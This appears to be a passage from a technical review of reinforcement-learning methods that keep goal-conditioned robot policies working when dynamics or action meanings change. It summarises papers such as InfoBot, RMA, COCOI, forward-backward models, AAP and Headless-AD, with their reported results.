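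*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) shows that acting randomly can be the best response to an unknown reward. In one example, a cookie is hidden in one of two jars, with probability 0.8 of being in the left one, and the searcher remembers nothing between attempts. A searcher who always looks left never finds a cookie in the right jar. The best strategy is to choose each jar in proportion to the square root of its probability, so the searcher looks left two thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. A searcher with a memory needs only 1.2. The same reasoning applies to a robot that has to guess its user's goal, but a goal-conditioned policy is normally given its goal, and a dynamics shift instead makes the effects of its actions uncertain.

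### Depending less on the goal

A different regulariser limits how much the goal influences the action. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, trained goal-conditioned policies to maximise

E[r] − β · I(A; G | S),

where I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between goal and action that Zhou and colleagues studied, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty equals the average divergence of the policy from its own default behaviour, meaning what it does in each state averaged over all goals. A robot in a flat might follow the same hallway towards the fridge or the front door and need to consult its goal only at the junction. The paper calls such places "decision states".

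In practice, one part of the network compresses the state and goal into a short code, and another chooses the action from the state and that code. The penalty applies to the information about the goal in the code, which is at least as much as the information about the goal that reaches the action.

Goyal and colleagues trained agents in simulated mazes with two rooms and tested them in mazes with ten or more. In mazes with ten small rooms, the regularised agent learned to reach the goal almost every time, while an ordinary goal-conditioned agent succeeded less than half the time. The agents could see the walls around them and their commands had the usual effects, so this is evidence that the regulariser helps with new maps, but it doesn't test dynamics shift.

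There is little reason to expect the same benefit after a dynamics shift. The default behaviour consists of habits such as "move ahead through the door", which depend on the old effects of the commands just as goal-directed choices do. Zhou and colleagues also found that low sensitivity to the goal is associated with poor performance on nearby subgoals. This is compatible with the InfoBot result, because the InfoBot penalty still lets the policy use the goal wherever doing so earns enough reward.

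One part of the method, its exploration bonus, might still work after action labels are swapped. After training, Goyal and colleagues freeze the network that produces the code and use it to reward a new policy for visiting decision states, with a bonus that shrinks with repeated visits. The bonus depends on the state and the goal but not on the action label. A junction is still a junction after "left" and "right" are swapped, so the bonus could guide exploration while the new policy learns what each label does, though nobody seems to have tried this.

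### Smoothing the policy's view of the world

In *ReRoGCRL*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied goal-conditioned policies whose observations are slightly wrong. Their attack makes a small change to the observed state and goal, chosen to move the network's internal representation towards that of a different state and goal. Their defence trains on these altered inputs and adds a regulariser that controls how the representation responds to them.

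The regulariser is necessary because an existing smoothing method works badly with goal-reaching rewards. That method gives two states similar representations if they have similar rewards and lead to similar next states. When the reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, almost all states have the same reward, so the network can't easily distinguish states that call for different actions.

The attack leaves the transitions alone, so the defence addresses an observation fault, not a dynamics shift.

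Smoothing could still affect robustness to motor strength indirectly. For example, the robot on a line described earlier tolerates a stronger motor if it responds less to its position, though it then approaches its goal more slowly. Smoothing a large network's representation might have a similar effect.

### Aiming for states that stay reachable

The next regulariser does target changed dynamics. When an action's effect changes, a successful robot may still pass through the same states, even though it needs different commands to reach them. In the corridor, a successful trip passes through cells 4 and 5 whether or not the labels are swapped. Several methods therefore train a policy to visit the same states as an expert and let it find the actions that lead there.

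Xue, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, point out that imitating an expert's states fails when some of them become unreachable. A car can safely cross a junction at high speed in light traffic, but imitating it in heavy traffic would be dangerous. They therefore imitate only states that are reachable under every version of the dynamics.

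The method, ASOR, works as an addition to other learning algorithms:

1. It collects data under several different dynamics.
2. In each batch, it picks out the states that have high value and that policies seem to visit often. Frequent visits serve as a sign that a state is reachable in all the versions.
3. It trains a network, the discriminator, to tell these states from the rest.
4. It adds a bonus to the reward for states that resemble the selected ones.

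Xue and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the gap between the best return and the return of a policy that stays close to the selected states. The bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the return, whereas earlier bounds grew with the square of 1/(1 − γ).

For one set of tests, Xue and colleagues recorded data from simulated robots with normal bodies, with three times the normal mass, and in a medium ten times as dense. Adding ASOR to an existing method for learning across dynamics raised the average normalised score from 0.36 to 0.45. Without the check for frequent visits the score was 0.39, so that check accounts for much of the gain. CQL, an ordinary method, still did far better on two of the twelve datasets. In other tests with changing wind, joint damping or traffic, ASOR had the best results in every environment, though only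 marginally for a running cheetah. Xue and colleagues attribute this small advantage to the fact that the cheetah cannot fall over, so changed dynamics hardly affect the states it can reach.

These are genuine dynamics shifts, and the results support the idea. They are weaker evidence of robustness in the strict sense, because the changes in mass and density were already in the training data, and in the tests with wind and damping the policy had a memory that could identify the current dynamics. The method also assumes a single fixed reward function, and Xue and colleagues state that it doesn't apply to tasks with several. A goal-conditioned policy has a different reward for every goal, so the method would need a separate judgement of which states are good for each goal.

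### Learning more than one solution

An entropy bonus rewards random actions in the hope that they produce different routes. Another approach rewards different routes directly. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020) describes SMERL, a method that learns a set of distinct policies for the same task. When conditions change, the robot tries them one after another for a few episodes to find one that still works. The paper reports better results than earlier diversity methods under various changes to the test conditions.

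If each of five solutions had a 30% chance of surviving a change, and their failures were independent, at least one would survive 83% of the time. Real solutions probably fail together more often than this, since they share the same motors. The robot must also be able to tolerate the failed attempts. And because every solution has to work in the original environment, the method would never learn "always left", which solves the corridor only when the labels are swapped.

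Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, studied how to keep several behaviours when reinforcement learning improves a policy first trained to imitate demonstrations. Their policy receives an extra input z, a number that selects a behaviour. A second network predicts z from the states the robot visits, and the policy gets a bonus when the prediction is accurate. The bonus therefore rewards differences in where the robot goes, not just in its actions. This matters for a robot arm with more joints than it needs, because it can move them in many ways while its hand follows the same path.

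They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal, that had learned to walk to four different places, any of which counted as success. With normal dynamics, after further training with an ordinary entropy bonus, the robot always succeeded but only ever went to one place, as it did after further training without the bonus. With the diversity bonus, it reliably reached an average of 3.67 of the four places. Entropy regularisation evidently doesn't always preserve different routes, even though it did when an arm pushed a puck.

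The researchers then immobilised one joint in one leg by setting its command to zero.

| Policy with the immobilised joint | Episodes that reached any goal | Average success over the four goals | Goals with at least 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 5% | 6% | 0 |
| Further training, no diversity bonus | 98% | 24% | 1 |
| Further training with diversity bonus | 69% | 69% | 2 |

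The diverse policy does worse in the first column but far better in the second, which is the one that matters to a user who wants the robot to go to a particular place. With the diverse policy, the robot reached three of the places in 79% to 98% of attempts, but the fourth in only 2%.

This is an action-semantics shift, since one command stopped working. However, both of the improved policies appear to have trained with the immobilised joint, so the result doesn't test robustness. The policy without that practice scored 5%, even though it could already walk to all four places. Longhini and colleagues had also deliberately chosen a mild fault. When they blocked the second joint instead, the robot fell over immediately, and no variety of destinations could help it.

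## Can a policy work out the new dynamics while it acts?

A policy can often work out new dynamics by comparing its recent commands with what happened next. Real four-legged robots do this in about half a second. This approach works best when training covered similar changes and a few wrong moves do no serious harm while the robot collects evidence.

### Keeping track of what is likely

When the context c is hidden, the task becomes one of *partial observation*, and the policy has to infer c from the robot's recent moves. A *belief* b(c) is the probability of each possible context given the moves so far. When the robot issues a in state s and arrives in s', Bayes' rule updates it to

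b_new(c) ∝ b(c) · p(s' | s, a, c).

The state and the belief together hold everything in the history that helps to choose an action, so the problem is fully observed again for a policy π(a | s, g, b). The goal doesn't appear in the belief update, so what a robot learns about the floor on its way to the fridge is still valid when it heads for the front door.

Suppose half of all corridors have swapped labels and the slip rate is 0.1. The robot starts in cell 3, issues "right" and arrives in cell 4. This has probability 0.9 with normal labels and 0.1 with swapped ones, so the odds are now 9 to 1 that the labels are normal.

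| Evidence so far | Odds, normal to swapped | Probability of normal labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| "Right" moved the robot right | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The second "right" also moved it right | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| The second "right" moved it left instead | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The robot with memory, from the section on randomisation, acts on these odds. Its 94% average combines 98.8% with normal labels and 88.9% with swapped ones, where its opening "right" usually moves it one cell the wrong way. If it starts in cell 1, next to the pit, the average drops to 44%. No policy can beat 50% from there, because either opening command has an even chance of sending the robot into the pit.

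How much evidence the robot needs also depends on the probability it gives swapped labels at the start. If only one corridor in a thousand has swapped labels, the robot needs four contrary moves in a row before it should conclude that the labels are swapped. If it starts with a probability of zero, no evidence will change that, because each update multiplies the previous probability, which is zero.

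Other contexts take longer to identify. It takes about 14 to 19 moves on average to tell, with odds of 9 to 1, whether a floor's slip rate is 0.1 or 0.3, because most moves look the same on both floors. This delay hardly matters in the corridor, where the best command is the same on either floor.

### Networks that estimate the context

An exact belief requires a list of possible contexts and the probability of every move under each. Engineers rarely have this for a real robot, but they can train a network to estimate the context by using simulations in which they know the true context.

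In *Preparing for the Unknown*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017) trained two networks to work out the dynamics while the robot acts, using *explicit system identification*. The first, the universal policy, takes the state and the true physical parameters as inputs and learns by reinforcement learning. The second learns to predict those parameters from the last three time steps. When the robot acts, the policy uses these predictions instead of the true values. All the robots were simulated, and their policies had no goal input.

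At first the combination did much worse than the universal policy given the true parameters. The second network had learned only from episodes in which the policy knew the parameters and so moved well. Its errors made the policy move oddly, which led to larger errors. Yu and colleagues fixed this by also training the network on episodes in which the policy acted on its mistaken predictions. After a few rounds, the combination performed close to the level reached with the true parameters.

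Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), applied a similar idea to a real four-legged robot walking forwards, again without a goal input:

1. In simulation, a network compresses 17 properties, such as load, friction and the strength of each motor, into 8 numbers. The walking policy takes these numbers as an input and learns together with this network.
2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to predict the 8 numbers from the last 50 states and commands, which cover half a second.
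3. On the real robot, the module updates its prediction about ten times a second, while the policy issues 100 commands a second.

Kumar and colleagues compared the method with several others in simulation, changing the physics about once a second at random.

| Method | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Policy with the true context | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Dynamics randomisation alone | 62.4% |
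| Explicit prediction of all 17 properties | 56.5% |
| RMA without its adaptation module | 52.1% |
| Searching for the 8 numbers with 40,000 steps of test data | 41.7% |

Explicit identification did worse than no identification. One reason may be that some properties affect the robot's sensor readings in the same way, so no network could tell them apart. The 8 numbers avoid this problem because they only have to capture how the robot should change its behaviour.

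In hardware tests, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic-wrapped feet in 90% of runs. Two of the 8 numbers changed when it began to slip and stayed changed after it recovered its normal gait, so the module was apparently tracking the surface and not just the stumble. The robot also carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate, although it had trained with loads of at most 6 kg. Without the module, it rarely fell under the heaviest loads but didn't move forward.

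Explicit identification can work well when fewer things vary. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) changed only a robot's trunk mass and the range of its joints. In simulation, predicting physical values and predicting a compressed code both worked nearly as well as giving the policy the true values. The researchers then tested the explicit version on a real Unitree Go2, with ten trials per condition.

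| Change to the robot | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| One leg's joints limited to 30% of their range | 20% | 80% |
| One leg's joints limited to 10% of their range | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |

Overall, the robot succeeded in 23 of 40 trials with adaptation and 5 of 40 without it, a clear difference even with so few trials. Adaptation also changed how the robot walked. With a restricted front leg, it used that leg as a crutch and swung the other one forward. Half the trials with a 5 kg load still failed, although the training loads went up to 7 kg.

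### Memory without a separate estimate

The puck-pushing policy of Peng and colleagues used a recurrent memory and learned everything by reinforcement learning, with no separate prediction of the physics. With this approach, the designer doesn't have to decide what the memory should record. Kumar and colleagues found that a policy fed the history directly walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation, and Li and colleagues found that a history-based policy did worse than both of their own methods. Both teams were proposing an alternative, so they may have put less effort into tuning the history-based policies. Still, a network could plausibly learn faster from the correct answer than from reward alone.

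Recurrent policies do have one advantage in principle, because they can learn to experiment. A robot that has to lift a box of unknown weight might nudge it first to gauge the weight. The policies of Yu and colleagues and of Kumar and colleagues learned with the true context as an input, so nudging the box would have given them no new information, and they had no reason to learn to do it. A recurrent policy trained without the context can learn to nudge the box first, because the information helps it get more reward.

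*Gradient-based meta-learning* changes the network's weights instead. It looks for starting weights θ that become good after a small update in a new context:

max_θ E_c[ J_c( θ + η·∇J_c(θ) ) ],

where J_c is the expected return in context c, the gradient ∇J_c says which change to the weights would raise it fastest, and η is the size of the update. For corridors with normal or swapped labels, a natural starting point is a policy that tosses a coin, because a short run of updates can turn it into either "always right" or "always left". Its first attempt then succeeds only half the time, far less often than the robot with a belief.

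Kumar and colleagues note that such methods have worked on real robots but need several attempts in the new environment. That is acceptable for a robot arm that can try again, but less so for a walking robot that may break when it falls.

### Evidence from touching the object

A robot arm that is still reaching for an object learns nothing about the object's weight. The outcome is equally likely under every context, so the belief update leaves the odds unchanged. *COCOI* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact in the design of a goal-conditioned pushing policy. The robot has to push an upright object, such as a cup or bottle, to within 5 cm of a target without tipping it over. A red dot in the camera image marks the target.

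The policy's critic receives three samples from earlier in the episode. Each sample consists of two images taken half a second apart and a reading from the robot's wrist force sensor. The robot records a sample only when the contact force exceeds 1 newton. A network encodes each sample and averages the results into a description of the context, which the critic uses to score possible actions.

Xu and colleagues compared COCOI with a policy without history, one that sampled at regular intervals, and one given the true mass and friction. Training covered friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.0 and masses from 0.05 to 0.5 kg.

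| Test condition | No history | Regular samples | COCOI | True mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training range | 51.1% | 63.4% | 73.2% | 73.8% |
| Friction 0 to 0.5 | 53.8% | 59.6% | 72.6% | 39.6% |
| Friction 1.0 to 1.5 | 32.1% | 44.2% | 47.2% | 38.2% |
| Mass 0.5 to 1.0 kg | 32.6% | 44.7% | 49.9% | 41.4% |
| New objects | 42.5% | 48.3% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| Stack of loose cups | 26.2% | 38.8% | 43.7% | 36.5% |

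On surfaces more slippery than in training, the policy given the true physical values did worse than the one given no information about the physics. The other three policies did about as well as before, so the task hadn't become harder. Xu and colleagues suggest that the policy had overfitted to its parameter inputs. A friction value of 0.2 was correct, but it was lower than any the network had received in training, so the network hadn't learned how to respond to it. COCOI instead receives images and forces, which may closely resemble those from training.

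Yu and colleagues had also found in simulation that, when they doubled the range of a pole's length and weight, their policy did significantly better with estimated parameters than with the true ones. So the performance of a policy that receives the true parameters isn't an upper limit outside the training range, though researchers often use it as one.

COCOI's success rate fell to between 47% and 50% with high friction or heavy objects. On a real robot, it succeeded in nine out of ten pushes. This is encouraging, but with only ten trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

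### A model that can pursue any goal

Unlike COCOI, which needs a reward during training, *forward-backward representations* learn from recorded moves without one, and a user can then specify any goal. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) showed that these representations break down when the recordings come from several dynamics, and fixed this by adding a belief about which dynamics apply.

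These models are built on the *successor measure*,

M^π(s, a, X) = Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ₊₁ ∈ X | s, a, π),

where the sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is the discounted time that the robot can expect to spend in a set of states X if it issues a in s and follows policy π from then on. Multiplying the time in each state by the reward there, and adding up, gives the expected return for any reward.

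A table of M for every policy would be enormous, so two networks approximate it:

M^π(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ B(s⁺) · ρ(s⁺).

Here s⁺ is a future state and ρ(s⁺) is how common it is in the data. The backward network B turns a future state into a vector, and the forward network F does the same for a state, an action and a *policy code* z. The code is itself a vector, of 100 or 150 numbers in these experiments, and selects one policy from a whole family:

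π_z(s) = the action a with the largest F(s, a, z)ᵀ z.

To send the robot to goal g, the user sets z = B(g). This takes no further training.

The method learns a single F from all the data, which is a problem when the dynamics vary. If half of the recorded corridors have swapped labels, F gives "left" and "right" the same score for every goal, just as a memoryless policy can't choose between them after randomised training.

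Bobrin and colleagues demonstrated this *interference* in a small grid world whose doors move between episodes. The robot sees only its coordinates, so closing a door changes what its moves do without the robot seeing the change. They sampled many policy codes and checked which action each one preferred in one state. Most codes agreed on the action that led to the open door after training on one layout, but they disagreed after training on two layouts, and the resulting policy performed poorly in both.

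They also proved a bound on the return that the policy loses compared with the best possible one:

average loss ≤ 3R/(1 − γ) · (ε_k + Δ).

R is the largest reward, and Δ is the error from limited data and imperfect training. The term ε_k is the smallest worst-case error with which one pair of networks can represent k different environments. It can't shrink as k grows, though Δ can, because more environments usually bring more data. The theorem is stated for new test environments, but ε_k is the worst error over the k training environments only. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the method should work on unseen dynamics, and evidence that it does has to come from experiments.

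### Adding a belief and separating the codes

The repair starts with a transformer that reads a set of recorded moves (s, a, s') and produces a vector h. It trains by predicting the next state from s, a and h, so h has to capture what distinguishes one environment from another, without anyone labelling the environments. The transformer ignores the order of the moves, which is reasonable for a fixed context. In the corridor, too, the final odds depend only on how many moves fit each labelling. The vector h serves as a belief, although it summarizes the evidence rather than listing probabilities.

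The forward network then receives h along with the policy code, so it can score the action "right" differently in different environments. The backward network is the same for all environments, because giving it h made the results worse.

A second change separates the policy codes by environment. Ordinary training draws codes uniformly from the surface of a sphere, so every environment uses the whole surface. Bobrin and colleagues instead draw them from a cluster centred on the direction of h. Codes for different dynamics then fall in different regions, so training on one region should interfere less with the others. A parameter κ sets how tight the clusters are. Clusters that are too loose overlap, and with clusters that are too tight the robot learns too few policies for each environment.

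With this clustering, the bound depends on the size of the largest cluster instead of the total number of environments. However, the bound is better read as motivation than as a guarantee, because the proof assumes that each cluster has its own parameters, while the real networks share weights between clusters.

The tests used four simulated settings: a grid of four rooms with moving walls and doors, a maze with moving walls, a four-legged "ant" walking in wind, and a robot scene with varying friction. In the last two, the unseen conditions lay outside the training range. The ant trained with wind from three quarters of all directions and was tested with wind from the remaining quarter. Friction ranged from 0.4 to 1.0 in training and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the unseen conditions. Each table cell gives the score on seen dynamics, then on unseen ones.

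| Method | Four rooms | Maze | Ant in wind | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward alone | 0.25, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.10 | 390, 250 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| HILP | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.45, 0.25 | 410, 410 | 0.50, 0.30 |
| Contextual-FB | 0.35, 0.18 | 0.30, 0.15 | 450, 350 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| With belief encoder | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.76, 0.45 | 680, 550 | 0.60, 0.45 |
| With encoder and clustering | 0.85, 0.61 | 0.88, 0.55 | 740, 640 | 0.70, 0.55 |
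| With true environment label | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.92, 0.08 | 780, 50 | 0.95, 0.00 |

(HILP learns a map in which distance reflects the number of steps between states. Contextual-FB adjusts the reward according to how typical a move is of the new environment.)

Bobrin and colleagues say their method achieves up to twice the return of earlier methods. On unseen dynamics, the full method scores 1.4 to 3 times as much as the best earlier method in the table. The gain is smallest in the friction test, which is also the closest to an everyday change in dynamics.

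The last row shows a more extreme version of COCOI's result. A policy that is told which training environment it is in does best on seen dynamics but very badly on unseen ones, because it never learned what a new environment's label means. A policy that uses the vector h can do better on unseen dynamics because similar dynamics get similar vectors. For the ant, the vectors lay almost on a circle, and their positions on it matched the wind direction, even for directions missing from training.

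*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. It trained a forward-backward model under randomised physics, with a history of recent moves as input. The robot reached a variety of goal poses and recovered from kicks and shoves. But when it tried to stand on one leg with 4 kg attached to its torso, it lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. After a search for a better policy code, with the network unchanged, it balanced for over 15 seconds. The network evidently contained a suitable policy, but the history alone wasn't enough to find it.

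### Covering the right changes

All of these encoders need training data from many different dynamics. Bobrin and colleagues' belief encoder improved rapidly with more training layouts up to about 25, but further layouts added less than 3%. This variety is easy to produce in simulation but not on real robots.

Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, therefore propose doing without identification. They train a forward-backward model on data from one environment and then choose a policy code from a few expert demonstrations. An ordinary method picks the code that best matches the expert's actions in the states the expert visited. Theirs picks the code with the smallest worst-case mismatch if changed dynamics had led the expert to other states more often:

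min_z max_T E_{s∼ρ_T}[ mismatch between π_z(s) and the expert's action in s ],

where T is any set of transition probabilities within a chosen distance of the original, and ρ_T describes how often the expert would visit each state under T. On simulated walkers, four-legged robots and cheetahs, the advantage over the ordinary method grew as researchers changed masses, friction or motor strength more. Choosing a code took 5 to 10 minutes instead of 1.

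Using an adversary to change which states the expert visits is a sensible option when only one environment is available, but it can't handle swapped actions. The expert's action in each state is still the correct one for the original environment, so after a swap, a policy that matches the expert perfectly would go the wrong way everywhere.

### Paying for evidence

The methods need different amounts of data. RMA uses the last half-second of ordinary walking. Bobrin and colleagues' encoder needs a trajectory of random exploration before the robot starts its task, and it performs poorly in the room and maze tests if that trajectory is much shorter than 100 steps. They acknowledge that random moves may not reveal the important differences in a complex environment. Random moves could also be unsafe for a robot in a real home, where it might fall down the stairs.

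*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) uses one of the slower methods. For each new condition, the researchers collected about 30 minutes of data on a real walking robot with 20 different policies. They used the data to correct a learned model of the dynamics, then retrained the walking policy inside that model. The original policy failed every trial, while the retrained one succeeded in four of five trials with a 15 kg load and all five on oiled ground. Collecting data for half an hour is reasonable when the change is permanent, but too slow for a robot that has just stepped onto ice.

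### Changes that arrive partway through

Old evidence can become misleading when the dynamics change mid-episode. Suppose a robot in a long corridor has seen 20 moves that fit normal labels, and then the labels swap. If it assumes that labels never change, it needs more than 20 contrary moves before it favors the swapped labels. If it allows a 1% chance of a swap at every move, its odds in favor of normal labels level off at about 88 to 1, and two contrary moves in a row are enough. But two slips in a row can also mislead it.

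Choosing how much history a network sees involves a similar trade-off. Li, Ai and colleagues found that their estimates improved with history length up to about 50 time steps, but they used 20 so that the robot would react sooner. When they added a 5 kg load or restricted a leg while the real robot was walking, the estimate settled within about 0.4 seconds and the robot changed its gait. They show example trials of these changes but no success rates. Kumar and colleagues' simulated results are stronger evidence, since RMA came within three points of a policy given the true context even though the physics changed about once a second.

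Bobrin and colleagues assume that the context is fixed for the whole episode, and their encoder depends on this. It ignores the order of the moves, so it can't separate old evidence from new. If the labels swapped halfway through a 100-step recording, the two halves would cancel out, and the robot would be as uncertain as it was at the start.

Another option is to track prediction error and resume training when it rises. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a test in which researchers cut the speed of three motors in one hind leg of a simulated four-legged ANYmal robot to a third. The system detected the change quickly, and its prediction error eventually fell below its original level. But until the new training took effect, the robot kept tripping and occasionally fell over.

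## Can an agent cope when its actions change their meaning?

An agent can cope with swapped, offset or dead commands if it learns what each command does during the episode instead of relying on what it did in training. In a test with left turns disabled, a navigation policy built this way reached 96% of its goals, while a standard policy reached 12%. Another approach keeps the knowledge of where to go and relearns only which command leads there. Either way, the agent has to try its commands, which can be dangerous, and it can't recover an ability its body has lost.

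### Why the last layer matters

A standard policy network ends in a linear layer. The earlier layers summarise the situation, the goal and the recent history in a vector b, and the last layer gives each command i the score

scoreᵢ = wᵢ · b,

where the weights wᵢ belong to that command alone. Zeng and colleagues argue that these weights tie the policy to the old effects of its commands. If "rotate 30 degrees" always turned the robot by 15 to 45 degrees in training, its weights suit only that range.

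A memory can help in principle, because b can contain evidence that the commands have changed. The corridor robot with memory copes with swapped labels this way, but its two commands can be assigned to their effects in only two ways. The robots of Zeng and colleagues have three forward moves, twelve turns and "end". The 15 commands other than "end" can be assigned to their effects in 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, ways. Zeng and colleagues conjecture that a linear layer has to treat each assignment as a separate case, so a network can't learn them all from examples.

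### Describing commands by their effects

Their alternative, the Action Adaptive Policy (AAP), represents each command by a vector eᵢ that depends on what the command has done so far in the episode:

1. The robot issues a command. An image network processes the camera images from before and after it, and the policy combines the result with the goal to describe the change.
2. A recurrent network uses this description to update a separate memory for that command and produces a new eᵢ. The network has the same weights for all commands and doesn't receive the command's name, so eᵢ can reflect only the effect.
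3. The *order-invariant head* scores each command from these vectors and b. It is a transformer without the usual markers of each input's position.

The score now has the form

scoreᵢ = f(eᵢ, b, E),

where E is the set of all the vectors and f is the same function for every command. If "left" and "right" swap effects, their vectors swap, and their scores swap with them.

The memory also protects the robot from misleading attempts. "Move ahead" does nothing in front of a wall, but the robot shouldn't treat the command as disabled after one such failure. AAP learns by reinforcement learning, with an extra task of predicting from eᵢ how the command will change the robot's state.

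All the movement vectors are identical at the start of an episode, so the robot has no information about what any of these commands does. When the corridor robot with memory starts this way and chooses at random whenever its evidence is tied, it succeeds 94% of the time with either labelling, about six percentage points less than the original policy achieves with normal labels. Starting without assumptions is therefore worthwhile only if more than about 6% of corridors have swapped labels.

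### Turning with half the commands dead

Zeng and colleagues disabled either the five left turns or the five right turns, and added 0.2 m to every forward move. They compared AAP with a standard recurrent policy, versions of RMA and meta-learning adapted to navigation, and a model-based policy that predicts the effects of commands but has a linear last layer. None of the policies had trained with disabled turns. The table shows the results with left turns disabled.

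| Policy | Point goal: success | Point goal: dead commands per episode | Object goal: success | Object goal: dead commands per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAP | 96.0% | 27.8 | 31.2% | 41.4 |
| Standard | 11.8% | 93.9 | 12.8% | 90.5 |
| Meta-learning | 29.2% | 83.1 | 18.7% | 80.1 |
| RMA | 12.5% | 94.4 | 9.3% | 95.9 |
| Model-based | 21.5% | 89.4 | 19.2% | 81.4 |

Without right turns, AAP reached 98.0% of point goals and 38.8% of object goals, and the best alternative, meta-learning, reached 28.6% and 26.2%.

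The standard policy issued 94 commands per episode that did nothing, which supports the earlier explanation that RobustNav robots with a broken turn failed because they got stuck repeating it. The physical handicap here was small because the robots could still turn by 180 degrees. Two working turns could replace any missing one (180 plus 150 degrees to the right equals 30 degrees to the left), whereas a RobustNav robot needed eleven.

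RMA may have done badly because its context was just two numbers, the offset in moves and the offset in turns. No pair of offsets describes a robot whose left turns don't work but whose right turns work normally.

AAP is less efficient than its success rate suggests. Zeng and colleagues write that it quickly avoids using disabled actions more than once, but it avoided repeating them in only 12.5% of point-goal episodes with left turns disabled and 18.4% of those with right turns disabled. It issued 28 disabled commands per episode, so it tried each of the five disabled turns between five and six times on average.

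### Familiar effects under new names

AAP's success rate also stayed roughly constant as the offset in turns grew to 180 degrees, while the other policies' rates fell steeply. Zeng and colleagues explain that the turns in training were 30 degrees apart and the offsets reached 15 degrees either way, so the robot experienced turns of every size. Even with an offset of 180 degrees, each action therefore produces a turn that the robot has already experienced from a different action.

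For forward moves, by contrast, training covered only distances from 0 to 0.3 m. With an offset of 0.2 m, the shortest move becomes 0.25 m, which is still within that range. With an offset of 0.4 m, the moves become 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 m, all outside it, and AAP's performance begins to fall. Even a command that does nothing was nearly familiar, since one of the twelve turns was 0 degrees. These tests are therefore strong evidence that AAP can recognise familiar effects when different commands produce them, but weaker evidence that it can use effects not seen in training.

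A harsher test used a simpler simulator, in which the agent pushed itself or a ball towards a target. The simulator rotated every push by a fixed angle, up to 90 degrees in training and between 120 and 180 degrees in the tests. AAP performed consistently at all angles. At 180 degrees, where each push goes in the opposite direction to the command, none of the other policies succeeded.

Both new parts of the network are necessary. AAP performed poorly when a linear last layer replaced the order-invariant head. When it kept the new head but used a fixed, learned vector for each command, it did about as well as the full version under mild offsets and worse under large ones.

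Zeng and colleagues also ran a test on a real robot, which had to find an apple or a chair while software added offsets to its commands. AAP succeeded in 65% of 20 episodes, against 30% for a standard policy trained with offsets and 25% for one trained without them. If AAP and the better standard policy were equally good, a difference this large would occur about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

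Under mild offsets, AAP took longer than the standard policies to reach its goals because it spent the start of each episode finding out what its commands did.

### New sets of commands

AAP has a fixed number of commands. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can also handle commands being added, removed or replaced. It builds on *algorithm distillation*, which trains a transformer to predict the next action in records of another agent's learning, from its first attempts to its later successes. Given its own history in a new task, the transformer then improves from attempt to attempt with no change to its weights.

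Ordinary algorithm distillation did worse with shuffled commands. Training it on shuffled command sets didn't help, and its success with shuffled commands was slightly lower than before. This agrees with the argument about linear layers, since 50 commands have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders. But one experiment doesn't prove that more data or a larger network would also fail.

Their version, Headless-AD, has no output layer with a slot for each command. It differs from the original in three ways:

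- **Random names.** Each command gets a random vector, and the vectors change at every training step. The network can't memorise what a vector means and has to work it out from the history. The vectors are at right angles to each other, so favouring one command doesn't accidentally favour another.
- **A list of options.** The input begins with the vectors of all available commands.
- **A vector as output.** The network outputs a vector, and the agent picks the command whose vector is most similar, or samples commands in proportion to their similarity. Training rewards similarity to the right command relative to all the others.

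The first tests were bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of reward. Headless-AD trained on problems with 4 to 20 options. Scores were scaled so that random choice gets 0 and Thompson sampling, a strong standard algorithm, gets 1. Headless-AD scored 0.97 with 20 options and 1.02 with 50.

In the second environment, Darkroom, the agent had to find a hidden cell in a grid. Each command was a sequence of three steps, which gives 125 commands. Headless-AD trained on 50 of them and averaged a success rate of 87% over five command sets, which included shuffled and entirely new commands. Many of the new commands ended in the same place as old ones, so the researchers also tried a stricter split. The training commands moved the agent 0, 1 or 3 cells and the test commands moved it 2, and performance dropped only slightly.

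| Version | Bandits, average score | Bandits, 50 options | Darkroom success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headless-AD | 0.98 | 1.02 | 87% |
| Without the list of options | 0.81 | 0.55 | 83% |
| Vectors not at right angles | 0.79 | 0.52 | 81% |
| Trained to copy the right vector exactly | 0.63 | 0.80 | 25% |

Headless-AD has to discover the goal from rewards, over as many as 1,000 attempts in Darkroom, because it isn't goal-conditioned. A robot that needs to reach a stated goal on its first attempt couldn't use Headless-AD as it is. Its input and output design could carry over to goal-conditioned policies, because the design doesn't depend on where the goal comes from.

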